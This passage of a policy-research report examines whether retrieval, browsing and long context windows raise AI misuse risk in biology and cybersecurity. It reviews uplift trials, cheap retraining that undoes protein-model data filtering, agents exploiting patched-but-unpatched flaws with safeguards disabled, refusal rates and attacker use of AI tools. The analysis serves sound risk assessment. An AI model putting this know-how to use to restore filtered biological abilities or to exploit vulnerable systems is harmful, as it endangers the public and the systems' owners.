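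The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The internet-only group could read papers, textbooks and forums and watch videos, but software blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies normally add, so the classifiers couldn't have hidden an effect.

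The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four participants with models did so (5.2%), compared with five who had the internet alone (6.6%). With only nine successes, this difference means very little. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

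The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with models also succeeded at this task about six days earlier on average. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, which they had not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes no effect and a small reduction in success, but it makes a very large average effect unlikely for these models and these users.

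The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Models therefore seem to have helped people start the tasks and get further, though they rarely helped them finish. Eight weeks may have been too short for some of that progress to lead to completed tasks.

The participants' conversations with the models show that people could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but that the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for a task that involved assembling DNA. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no quicker to request the right ones. Both groups called YouTube helpful more often than any other resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that video conveys sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like,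 better than text does.

The trial measured the value of having a model, which differs from the value of supplying the model with information. Participants could copy text from the web into a model, and their four hours of training before the trial included exercises on giving documents to one. The description of the models doesn't mention whether the models could search the web themselves. About 60% of the group with models uploaded images for analysis, and those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. This comparison directly concerns supplied information, but it doesn't show that the images were useless, because people may have uploaded more of them when things were going badly.

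### Novices at a computer

Models made a much larger difference in a trial that involved no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of computer-based biology problems to 57 novices, some of whom worked on a single problem for up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had a technical background and could program, and each used one or the other. The group with models could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, but only once an hour. Participants in this trial therefore clearly had a model that could search, which is not clear for the laboratory trial.

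Access to models raised adjusted accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, were 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The table gives average scores on four of the tests.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
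| Solving problems in virology experiments | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Questions about human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A programming task involving DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | no figure |
| A long virology design task, key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% | no figure |

The first three rows are evidence against the view that search is enough. Both groups had internet access, and the group without models also had plenty of time, but it did far worse. Novices with models outscored experts on the two tests with expert figures in the table, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

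For the task in the last row, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper describing the method, and models then made no clear difference. The researchers suspect this was because participants only had to read the paper and no longer had to search the literature. In the formula, f was already close to 100% for everyone, and the models didn't raise u. If that explanation is right, much of a model's value in the other tasks may come from finding and selecting information, and less from explaining a document the person already has.

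However, this is only one task, the researchers accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help. The researchers also didn't give the models the paper, so the task doesn't cleanly test a model reading the same document as its user. Across the study, participants most often rated explanations of concepts as the most useful kind of help (35%), ahead of finding information (25%), which doesn't fit the idea that models help mainly by searching.

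The models often did better alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices using models averaged 25.3%. People who learned to use models better could therefore gain more than these participants did. But ordinary beginners might gain less, because some participants already had experience testing language models, and most of those who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour.

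Of the study's participants with access to models, 89.6% gave no sign in their notes of difficulty getting past safeguards. This suggests that safeguards rarely stopped people from working on these problems, though it is weaker evidence than a count of refusals, since someone could meet a refusal without mentioning it.

Models helped much more here than in the laboratory because the computer tasks resemble the written tests on which models do well, and a correct answer completes the task. In a laboratory, a person with a correct answer still has to carry out the procedure, notice when something has gone wrong and work out why. Both trials used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not indicate the worst case for the most advanced models.

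Neither trial isolates the effect of supplied information. Isolating it would require a third group whose model could neither search nor read uploaded documents. The difference in results between that group and one whose model could do both would be the contribution of retrieval and long context windows. Developers can make a similar comparison without human participants by testing the same model with browsing switched on and off.

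### Browsing in developers' own tests

OpenAI did this for deep research, a product that searches the web at length and writes reports. The results are hard to interpret because, as with BrowseComp, a browsing model can come across a test's answers online. OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, a safety report from February 2025, describes this problem, which OpenAI calls contamination.

The card reports scores with and without browsing for hacking puzzles, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable system. With 12 attempts at each college-level puzzle, the model solved 55% without browsing and 91% with it. On single attempts with browsing, the success rate was 56.8%. When OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions online, the rate fell to 39%, which was within the margin of error of the rate without browsing. Nearly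 all the apparent benefit of search on this test therefore came from finding published solutions to the same puzzles.

OpenAI rated deep research as a medium risk for biology, finding that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Several tests also indicated that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, which would have counted as high risk. One of the tests, WMDP-Bio, is public, so a browsing model might find its answers online. OpenAI also had unpublished tests, which avoid this problem.

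A few months later, OpenAI combined deep research with a tool that operates websites, a terminal for running programs and connections to a user's own files to make ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the company treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, defined as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached this threshold, but applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

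A precautionary rating, such as OpenAI's High rating for ChatGPT agent, doesn't show how much of a model's ability comes from its weights and how much from what it can look up. OpenAI had found that its o3 model, from the same family, did not reach the High threshold. ChatGPT agent could browse, but the two models differed in other ways as well. In the deep research system card, OpenAI had already predicted that its models would soon cross the threshold, and it later treated the reasoning model in GPT-5 as High too.

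ChatGPT agent can always browse, but because of contamination, the capability tests in its system card are ones where OpenAI plots only models without browsing "where relevant". This makes sense for measuring how well a model reasons, but a person with harmful intentions would leave browsing on. The scores may therefore understate the risk if real papers would have helped, though a score with browsing is too high if the model finds the answer key. The best remedy is a set of unpublished questions that a model can answer better by reading the published literature.

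OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 further training in biology and offered the result, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, only to trusted organisations such as qualified research institutes and government partners. The added ability comes from training, not from documents supplied later. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested refusals in GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model from 2026, before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, compared with more than 90% for the best models on the same test, and answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly. These refusal rates may not hold when a model has documents to read, given how much documents weakened refusals in the retrieval experiments.

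### Unpublished and restricted data

A long context window, or a private collection with a retrieval system, can give a model data that no search engine can reach, such as a laboratory's unpublished results or a restricted database. The objection that search is enough doesn't apply to this data. ChatGPT agent, for example, can connect to a user's Google Drive. OpenAI blocks the agent from some websites linked to harmful or illegal activity, but this doesn't stop it from reading a file that the user already has.

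A different limit applies instead. The person has to get the data first, and a model's search tool doesn't help with that, so f is the same with or without the model:

- uplift = f × (u′ − u)

Suppose one person in a thousand could get a particular dataset, and a model raised the chance of using it successfully from 20% to 30%. The uplift would be 10 percentage points for someone with the data and 0.01 percentage points averaged over everyone. That small average could still matter, because people usually restrict biological data when its misuse could be unusually serious.

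The uplift also depends on who has the data. A scientist who produced it or has permission to use it usually has the training to interpret it, so u is already high and a model adds less. Someone who stole it or found it in a leak may understand very little of it, and so might gain the most from a model that can explain the files. But this person would still lack the equipment and manual skill needed for the laboratory tasks that beginners found so difficult. An expert could gain too, since a model might read thousands of pages of records faster than any person. OpenAI found in early 2025 that deep research could already help experts with planning.

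The Kalamang and open-book experiments showed that models can use information that was not in their training data, but they did not show how much this helps the person who supplies the information. Neither uplift trial gave participants private data. The closest evidence comes from the design task, in which every participant had the key paper and models made no clear difference. That result doesn't settle the question, because it comes from one flawed task and a single published paper is a poor substitute for a large private dataset.

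For private data, the premise avoids the objection about search but applies to far fewer people. It also matters more for long context windows and private collections than for web search. Controlling the data itself is therefore important, and several researchers have proposed restricting the most dangerous biological datasets.

### Models that read proteins and genomes

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. There are 20 common kinds, each with its own letter, so scientists can write a protein as a string of letters, usually a few hundred long. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings. In the most common kind of training, software hides some letters and the model learns to predict them. In doing so, it learns which combinations of amino acids tend to occur in working proteins. Scientists use these models to predict which changes would damage a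 protein or which parts of it touch when it folds.

Some of these models also use related sequences at test time. Proteins that descend from a common ancestor often have the same structure and function, even in distantly related species. If 500 relatives of an enzyme all have the same amino acid at one position, a change there would probably stop the enzyme working, whereas a change at a position that varies among them is more likely to be harmless. A model can learn this by comparing the sequences it is given, even if it didn't see them in training.

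Tranception, a protein model from 2022, combines its own prediction with one based on the relatives that a search finds. In simplified form, the rule is:

- log P = (1 − α) × log P(model) + α × log P(relatives)

P(model) is the probability that the model gives to an amino acid at some position, P(relatives) reflects how often that amino acid occurs there among the relatives, and α sets how much weight the relatives get. For example, if α is one half, a P(model) of 5% and a P(relatives) of 45% combine to give 15% before rescaling. Protriever, a more recent system, learns to find useful relatives by comparing vectors, much as dense retrieval does with text. Both systems use retrieval augmentation, but they retrieve sequences instead of documents.

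Genome models need long context windows partly because they often treat each letter of DNA (A, C, G or T) as a separate token, whereas a token of English text usually covers several letters. Parts of a genome that work together can also be too far apart for a short window to hold both. In humans, for example, a stretch of DNA that controls a gene can lie hundreds of thousands of letters away from it. Evo 2, an open-weight genome model, has a window of about a million letters, which is enough for the complete genome of some simple bacteria or for many shorter genomes side by side.

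The main worry about a chatbot is that it might help a novice reproduce a known threat, while the worry about a protein or genome model is that it might help someone design a new one. That would take more skill, because the model's predictions are useful mainly to people who can test them in a laboratory. Anyone can search the public sequence databases, but a search engine can't predict how an altered protein will behave, so the objection that search is enough is weaker for these models.

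### What filtering removes from sequence models

Developers of biological models have mostly relied on filtering training data as a safeguard. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The data for ESM3-open, the public version of a large protein model, leaves out a large set of viral proteins. Earlier research found that this omission made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

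Maiwald and colleagues tested the approach more systematically in October 2026. They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of an existing model, ESM-2. They trained some on all the data and others on filtered data. The filters ranged from removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the entries) to removing all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%). By the usual formula, the largest model took about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP to train, roughly 1/1,800 of the European threshold.

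Filtering reduced the models' accuracy on viral proteins, as intended, and the reduction was greater in larger models. One test measured accuracy as the rank correlation between each model's ranking of mutations and laboratory measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement. From the smallest to the largest model, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when the researchers removed all viral proteins from the training data. For other proteins, it rose by almost the same amount with the filter (0.231) as without it (0.232). In the 650-million-parameter models, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but the loss of accuracy on viral proteins was only about 1.6 times as large.

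When the researchers trained the filtered models on the missing viral proteins, the models regained nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, about 0.4% of the original training compute, which would cost less than $80. The cost rose with model size, so it might be a serious obstacle for much larger models. It also doesn't include finding the right data. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that a shortage of good data would make filtering hard to undo in language models, but that obstacle is much smaller for proteins because most of the relevant data is public.

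When the researchers trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model in ranking viral mutations. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so a gap remained. Developers therefore can't assume that a filter will keep its full effect when users train a model only on permitted data.

All these experiments changed the models' weights, so they don't show whether supplying the missing sequences as input would achieve the same result without changing the weights. Maiwald and colleagues did not test this. They suggest that giving viral proteins as input to models such as Tranception and Protriever might make filtering less effective, and could take fewer resources than further training. They also mention research in which others trained Evo 2 on some of the genomes that its developers had left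 out. This improved some dual-use abilities, but without an unfiltered version of Evo 2, nobody could measure how much of the lost ability it restored. Because that research also changed the weights, it doesn't show whether supplying the missing genomes in Evo 2's million-letter context window would have the same effect.

There are two reasons to expect at least a partial recovery. Related sequences carry much of the information a model needs to judge a mutation, and a model built to use them wouldn't have to learn them during training. The experiments with partial filters also suggest that a model's skill with one family of viruses depends largely on data from that family, which a user would supply. But the model's design has to be suitable. ESM-2 normally reads one protein at a time, so its users can't simply add related sequences to the input. A model that has never seen viral proteins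 might also use them less well than one that has.

A version of the search objection applies here too. Biologists have compared related sequences with ordinary software for decades, so anyone who has those sequences can already count which positions vary. A filtered model adds uplift only if it predicts better than that comparison. An experiment could test this by scoring the comparison alone, then a filtered and an unfiltered model, each with and without the related sequences in its input. The results would still not measure danger directly, because no benchmark yet relates scores on these tests to the ability to cause harm, as Maiwald and colleagues point out.

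## Cyber risk: current vulnerability information and whole codebases

Up-to-date information matters more for cyber risk than for biological risk because a software flaw becomes much less useful to an attacker once people have installed the patch. Public notices describe thousands of such flaws, and an attacker needs no special access to give a model one of these notices.

### The time between disclosure and repair

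A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a system or damage it, and an exploit is a working method of doing so. When a researcher reports a vulnerability, the software's maker writes a fix, called a patch. A short description usually appears in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database, a public list that gives each flaw an identifier. Anyone can then read about the flaw while many computers still run the old version. Security researchers call it a one-day vulnerability at this stage. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about.

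Patches can take a long time to reach everyone. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. Almost two months after its disclosure, 3% of the secure websites among the million most popular sites were still vulnerable. Some critical systems stay unpatched for months or years.

Many of the flaws most useful to attackers are newer than a model's training data, but retrieval can supply the notices that describe them. Many of these notices don't explain how to exploit the flaw, so the model still has to work that out.

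### GPT-4 with and without the public description

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) measured how much a description of a vulnerability helps an agent exploit it. They collected 15 known flaws in open-source software, 14 of them from the CVE database, and reproduced them on isolated computers. Their agent used OpenAI's GPT-4 and could browse websites, run programs and search the web. It exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when given the descriptions and one (7%) without them.

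The agent had five attempts at each flaw, and a flaw counted as exploited if any attempt succeeded. With the description, 40% of single attempts succeeded. Fifteen flaws is a small sample, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. The exact 95% confidence intervals for success within five attempts are about 60% to 98% with the description and below 1% to 32% without it. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of those.

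Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited it in only one. If the description's only use had been to tell GPT-4 which flaw to attack, it should have succeeded in about four of those five, so the description probably also supplied details that the attack required. Fang and colleagues also noticed that, without a description, the agent tended to choose one type of attack and keep trying variations of it.

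The experiment's main weakness is that the agent could search the web and may have found exploit code that others had already published. If so, the 87% partly measures GPT-4's ability to find and run finished attacks. That would weaken Fang and colleagues' claim about GPT-4's own skill more than Hooker's argument about retrieval, since published exploit code is also supplied information. The result is also hard to check, because Fang and colleagues withheld their instructions to the agent at OpenAI's request and judged success by hand.

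GPT-3.5 and eight models with public weights exploited none of the flaws, even with the descriptions. They were much worse at using the tools. The descriptions therefore didn't measurably help models that couldn't do the rest of the work.

*CVE-Bench* (2025) later found a smaller effect when it tested three agents on real flaws in web applications. The highest success rate was 13% without descriptions of the flaws and 25% with them. One agent, AutoGPT, sometimes did better without a description because it could find an easier flaw than the one described.

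### More information about the same flaw

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, built a much larger test from 1,507 past flaws in 188 open-source projects. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the old version of a program but not the patched one. This shows that the agent has reached the flaw, though turning a crash into control of a computer is usually much harder. CyberGym has four levels, each of which adds to the information in the previous one:

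- Level 0 supplies the source code of the old version.
- Level 1 adds a description of the flaw, including its type and approximate location.
- Level 2 adds a record of the functions the program was running when a known input crashed it.
- Level 3 adds the patch and the repaired source code.

GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0. Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, which documents a separate implementation of the test, lists the original level 1 score as 9.4%. Wang and colleagues report that the extra information at levels 2 and 3 again raised success greatly. The level 0 score understates the agent's general ability to find flaws, because the agent gets no credit for crashing the program through a different flaw.

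Information about a flaw's location helped, but the agent still had to write an input that triggered the flaw. When the known crashing input was longer than 100 bytes, as it was for about two-thirds of the flaws, GPT-4.1 succeeded less than 8% of the time. A program with a long crashing input usually checks its input in complicated ways, and the agent has to pass those checks before it can reach the flaw.

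Researchers disagree about which level is most realistic. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) argues for level 1, which resembles the position of a developer with a bug report, and against levels 2 and 3 because they leak part of the solution. But a published patch gives a real attacker the same kind of help. Wang and colleagues designed level 3 to represent the period when a patch exists but few people have installed it.

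Scores at level 1 have risen quickly. The best model in the original study, GPT-5 with extra reasoning, reached 22.0%. A summary page, also titled *CyberGym*, lists 51% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Claude Mythos Preview. Several companies now claim more than 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst. All these agents received the same kind of description, so the improvement from 22% to 83% came from better models and agent software. It is much larger than the 6 points that GPT-4.1 gained from having the description.

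The newest scores are less precise than they look. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, found inconsistent materials in 22.4% of the tasks, such as a description that pointed to a different flaw or a patch that left part of the problem in place. In one full run of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, the score fell from 85.3% to 78.8% when they required the model to trigger the intended flaw rather than any flaw absent from the patched version. They used language models for many of these judgements and say the results need independent checking.

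Memorised answers could also inflate scores on older flaws, although Wang and colleagues found no strong effect in the original CyberGym study. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, tests them on flaws more recent than CyberGym's and also grades the agents' repairs.

### What a patch gives away

Many companies distribute a patch only as a compiled program, which a computer can run but a person can hardly read. Comparing the old and new versions can still reveal what the patch fixed, though this used to take experts days or weeks. Wijayadi and colleagues tested whether agents could do it, using 100 flaws from 53 open-source projects. They compiled the programs, removed the names and other clues that normally help an analyst, and gave the agents no source code or descriptions.

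With both versions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 found an input that triggered the flaw in 88% of the tasks and built a working exploit in 20%. Claude Opus 5 triggered the flaw in 85% and built an exploit in 6%. Kimi K3 triggered it in 64% and built no exploits. The researchers had permission to switch off the models' safeguards, so ordinary users would probably get less help.

A further test on 20 of the tasks measured what the patched version contributed. Giving GPT-5.6 the patched version as well as the old one raised the share of tasks in which it triggered the flaw from 55% to 90%. The share in which it exploited the flaw rose from 10% to 25%, a difference of only three tasks. The patch sometimes led the agent directly to the flaw and sometimes helped it abandon a mistaken first idea and look elsewhere. Written descriptions did not reliably improve success.

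| Test | Model or agent | What the agent had to do | Information added | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 | Exploit the flaw | Public description | 7% | 87% |
| *CVE-Bench* | Best of three agents | Exploit the flaw | Description | 13% | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Cause a crash | Description | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | Cause a crash | Patched program | 55% | 90% |
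| Wijayadi and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | Exploit the flaw | Patched program | 10% | 25% |

The rows use different flaws, agents and numbers of attempts, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In every row, the added information raised success by about 60% or more. The model received all of it through its input, without further training.

### Attackers and a library of old cases

Evidence from real attackers is harder to interpret. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers experimenting with "wooyun-legacy", an add-on for Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. The add-on contains knowledge distilled from more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases that the Chinese reporting platform WooYun collected between 2010 and 2016. It puts some of this material into the model's input before the model examines a program. According to Google's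 analysts, this steers the model to read code more like an experienced specialist and to notice logic flaws it might otherwise miss.

The report establishes that the add-on was publicly available on GitHub and that attackers tried it. It doesn't measure how well the model did with and without the add-on, or link the add-on to any particular flaw or attack. The explanation of how the add-on helps is plausible, but it is based on the design rather than on test results. A proper test would give one model the same unfamiliar programs with and without the add-on, then count the real flaws it found and the false alarms.

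WooYun's cases are also old and public, so they don't illustrate the need for up-to-date knowledge. They probably help by serving as worked examples. Research on long lists of examples suggests that a model benefits mostly from examples that resemble the problem at hand, so the add-on would help most with programs that repeat old mistakes. A large model may have learned many of the same patterns in training, which would reduce the benefit further.

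Other cases in the report come closer to Hooker's concern. Google saw a group that it calls APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse different CVE entries and check exploits for them. In another case, Google suspected attackers linked to China of using AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One of the agents used a memory system to record which parts of the target an attacker could reach. The agent built this record during the operation, so it could not have come from training. Again, Google reports that the system was used but not how much it contributed.

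*AgentCyberRange* (2026) includes simulated company networks and gives the agent different levels of information about the target. At the lowest level, the agent starts from a single address. At a higher level it also receives a map of the network, and above that it receives details such as known flaws or the locations of leaked passwords. Much of this information would be private in a real company, so an attacker would have to obtain it before a model could use it, as with a restricted biological dataset.

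### Following a flaw through many files

A program's source code is itself supplied information, and it is often too long for a context window. The median program in CyberGym has 1,117 files and 387,491 lines. At roughly ten tokens a line, that is almost four million tokens, several times the million-token windows of late 2026. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a later test by the same research group, uses programs with a median of 613,227 lines.

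A large context window matters because a flaw may not be visible in any one file. One file might read a number from a user's document, a second might pass it on unchanged, and a third might use it without checking it. A model with all three files in its window can compare them, whereas a model that sees them one at a time needs some record of what the earlier ones did.

But the model doesn't need the other 1,114 files. A programmer usually follows a value by searching for the name of the function that receives it, and an agent can do the same. Code is easier to search than prose because a function normally keeps the same name throughout the program. In one CyberGym task, the description named the faulty function. GPT-4.1 searched the code for that name, read the relevant part, found a sample file in the right format and reproduced the flaw on its second attempt. On average, the agent used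 about 30 commands for listing and searching files per level 1 task.

Agents still benefit from a longer window, because each search adds text to their input. Fang and colleagues' agent read an average of 347,000 tokens per run and wrote only 1,700, because web pages and program logs are long. They suspected that GPT-4's limited window reduced the agent's performance. Wang and colleagues saw some runs fail when a command printed a huge file and overfilled the window. Software can prevent that failure by shortening the output, but an agent also needs room for the results of a long investigation.

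Giving a model more code doesn't always help. The small models that Bansal and colleagues tested became worse at finding a one-line mistake as the surrounding code grew. Search limits this distraction but can miss a file that nobody thought to look for. A long window is most useful when two connected parts of a program share no name to search for. For flaws that are easier to follow, a good search tool may work nearly as well.

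Wijayadi and colleagues' results are some evidence that agents can trigger flaws without names or a view of the whole program. Their compiled programs had a median of 2,794 functions, with the original names removed. The agents explored them by reconstructing parts of the code, running the programs and observing what happened. GPT-5.6 triggered most of the flaws.

### The same information in defenders' hands

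Defenders can use every kind of public information used in these experiments. A company's retrieval system can match a new notice about version 4.2 to the machines that run it, and an agent can check whether the flaw is reachable on each one. Google uses one AI system, Big Sleep, to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to repair them. Wang and colleagues found 34 zero-days and 18 incomplete patches in their tests and reported the new flaws to the projects' maintainers.

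Knowing about a flaw also makes repair much easier. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 82.3% of flaws when it received an input that caused the crash. When it had to find and demonstrate a flaw itself before repairing it, only 19.2% of attempts ended in a patch that passed the tests, and in 7.6% the flaw was the one the test's designers had in mind. The agent therefore struggled mainly with finding and demonstrating a flaw, which a good report has already done for the defender.

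Defenders often have better information than attackers. They can read the source code, design documents and settings of their own private software, and search it for flaws before releasing it. An attacker may have only the compiled version or a web address. With open-source software, this advantage disappears because both sides can read the same files.

The defender's work takes longer, however, because a patch must remove the flaw without breaking anything else, and then thousands of users have to install it. An attacker needs only one working exploit and one machine that is still vulnerable. Publishing a patch protects users who install it promptly, but it also gives attackers a clue to the flaw, which they can exploit on machines that haven't been updated. If models shorten the time from patch to exploit from weeks to hours, defenders gain little from finding flaws faster unless users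 also install patches faster.

### Flaws that nobody has described

Models in 2026 can often find flaws without a description, which weakens the case that access to up-to-date notices is what makes these models dangerous. *CyberEvolver* (2026) collects results from CVE-Bench over time. In March 2025, the best agents exploited 8% to 10% of the flaws when given no descriptions. In February 2026, OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex, which was given neither descriptions nor source code. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI used 34 of the 40 tasks and its own agent software. Still, descriptions could raise that 90% score by at most ten percentage points.

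In CyberGym's open-ended search, GPT-5 found 22 previously unknown flaws when given only source code. Google's report also describes a criminal group that planned to use a zero-day against a popular administration tool on a large scale. Google has "high confidence" that the group used an AI model, though not Gemini, to help find and exploit the flaw. It infers this from the style of the attackers' program, which included tutorial-like comments and an invented severity score.

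Models still differ in ability when they all have the same information. Anthropic tested its models on 41 known flaws. All the models could trigger the flaws they were given, but only those from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress on the next stage of exploiting V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests this later stage on 898 real flaws. Once a model knows where a flaw is, its skill at exploiting the flaw matters more than another description of it.

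Supplied information could still help agents a lot on harder tests. In AgentCyberRange, GPT-5.5 received only the addresses of 15 web applications, which contained 110 flaws in total. It found an average of 16% of the flaws per run, and 28% across three runs combined. Telling an agent which pages contain flaws would spare it much of the search. GPT-5.6's results with patched programs show a similar benefit, even though that model can already find many flaws alone.

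The benefit of a description therefore seems to depend on how difficult the task is for the model. GPT-3.5 gained nothing from descriptions because it couldn't act on them, GPT-4 gained 80 percentage points, and GPT-5.3-Codex rarely needed them on a comparable test. A model that works without a description still uses supplied information. It reads the program's code or observes the program as it runs, and either may be newer than anything in its training data. Hooker's third premise holds for cyber risk, but the essential information is increasingly the program itself, which an attacker can often download, rather than a description of its flaws.

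## Whether training-compute thresholds miss the risk

Hooker's last step, that training compute can stop indicating risk, depends on the law as well as the technology. A rule could count the compute used to lengthen a context window or train a search agent, or it could cover a model for reasons other than compute. The European rules do some of both, while the American ones cover models based on their training compute.

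### What counts in Europe

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the total compute used to train a model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider (roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, especially any that directly changes its parameters. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

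Further training on long documents changes a model's parameters, so it counts toward the model's training compute. Applying YaRN without fine-tuning adds nothing to the total. Training a search agent also counts, and the practice searches that reinforcement learning requires seem to count as well. When a provider trains a model on data that isn't public, it must include the compute used to generate that data, including any data it discarded. If the provider generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

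Under two exceptions that matter for search agents, providers needn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible data or to train a parent model whose outputs teach a smaller one. Zhu and colleagues' agent learned from 200 searches by GPT-5.1, but none of GPT-5.1's training compute would count towards the agent's total.

The guidelines don't mention retrieval indexes. Building one doesn't change the parameters of the model that writes the answers, and the Act's explanation of cumulative compute refers to activities "prior to deployment". A user who indexes a private collection does so after deployment. A provider that shipped an index with its model would have a weaker case for leaving the indexing compute out of the total, but encoding a billion tokens takes too little compute to matter. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, and most context extensions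 add less compute than that.

The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run to the end of its use, so a provider that lengthens the context window a year after release must add that compute to the original total. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the result only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a working test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Lengthening a window or connecting a search engine normally takes far less.

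### California, New York and the revoked federal order

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025 as SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It therefore includes training a model to handle longer inputs or to use search. Adding a retrieval index leaves the model unchanged, so it is hard to call that a modification. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same threshold and, since the state amended it, similar definitions.

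SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model gives a user if a substantially similar version is publicly accessible elsewhere. The exclusion wouldn't apply to information from a private dataset. Even for public information, it has the same weakness as the objection that search is enough, because a beginner may need a model's help to use a public text.

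Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had a second threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequences. The largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained used about a seventeenth of that. Evo 2, a genome model released a month after the revocation, would have exceeded the threshold. It has 40 billion parameters, and training it on about 9 trillion letters of data took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula.

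| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Training for a longer window | Training a search agent | Indexing a collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Probably doesn't count |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Counts | Counts | Probably doesn't count |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Probably counts | Probably counts | Probably doesn't count |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological sequence models | Probably counted | Probably counted | Probably didn't count |

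### Designation below the threshold

Ansari says that the European threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code do not address inference. None of their thresholds counts test-time compute, but the AI Act has a second way to classify a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as amended to 27 July 2026, the Commission can decide that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of a model with "high impact capabilities". It can do this whatever the model's training compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

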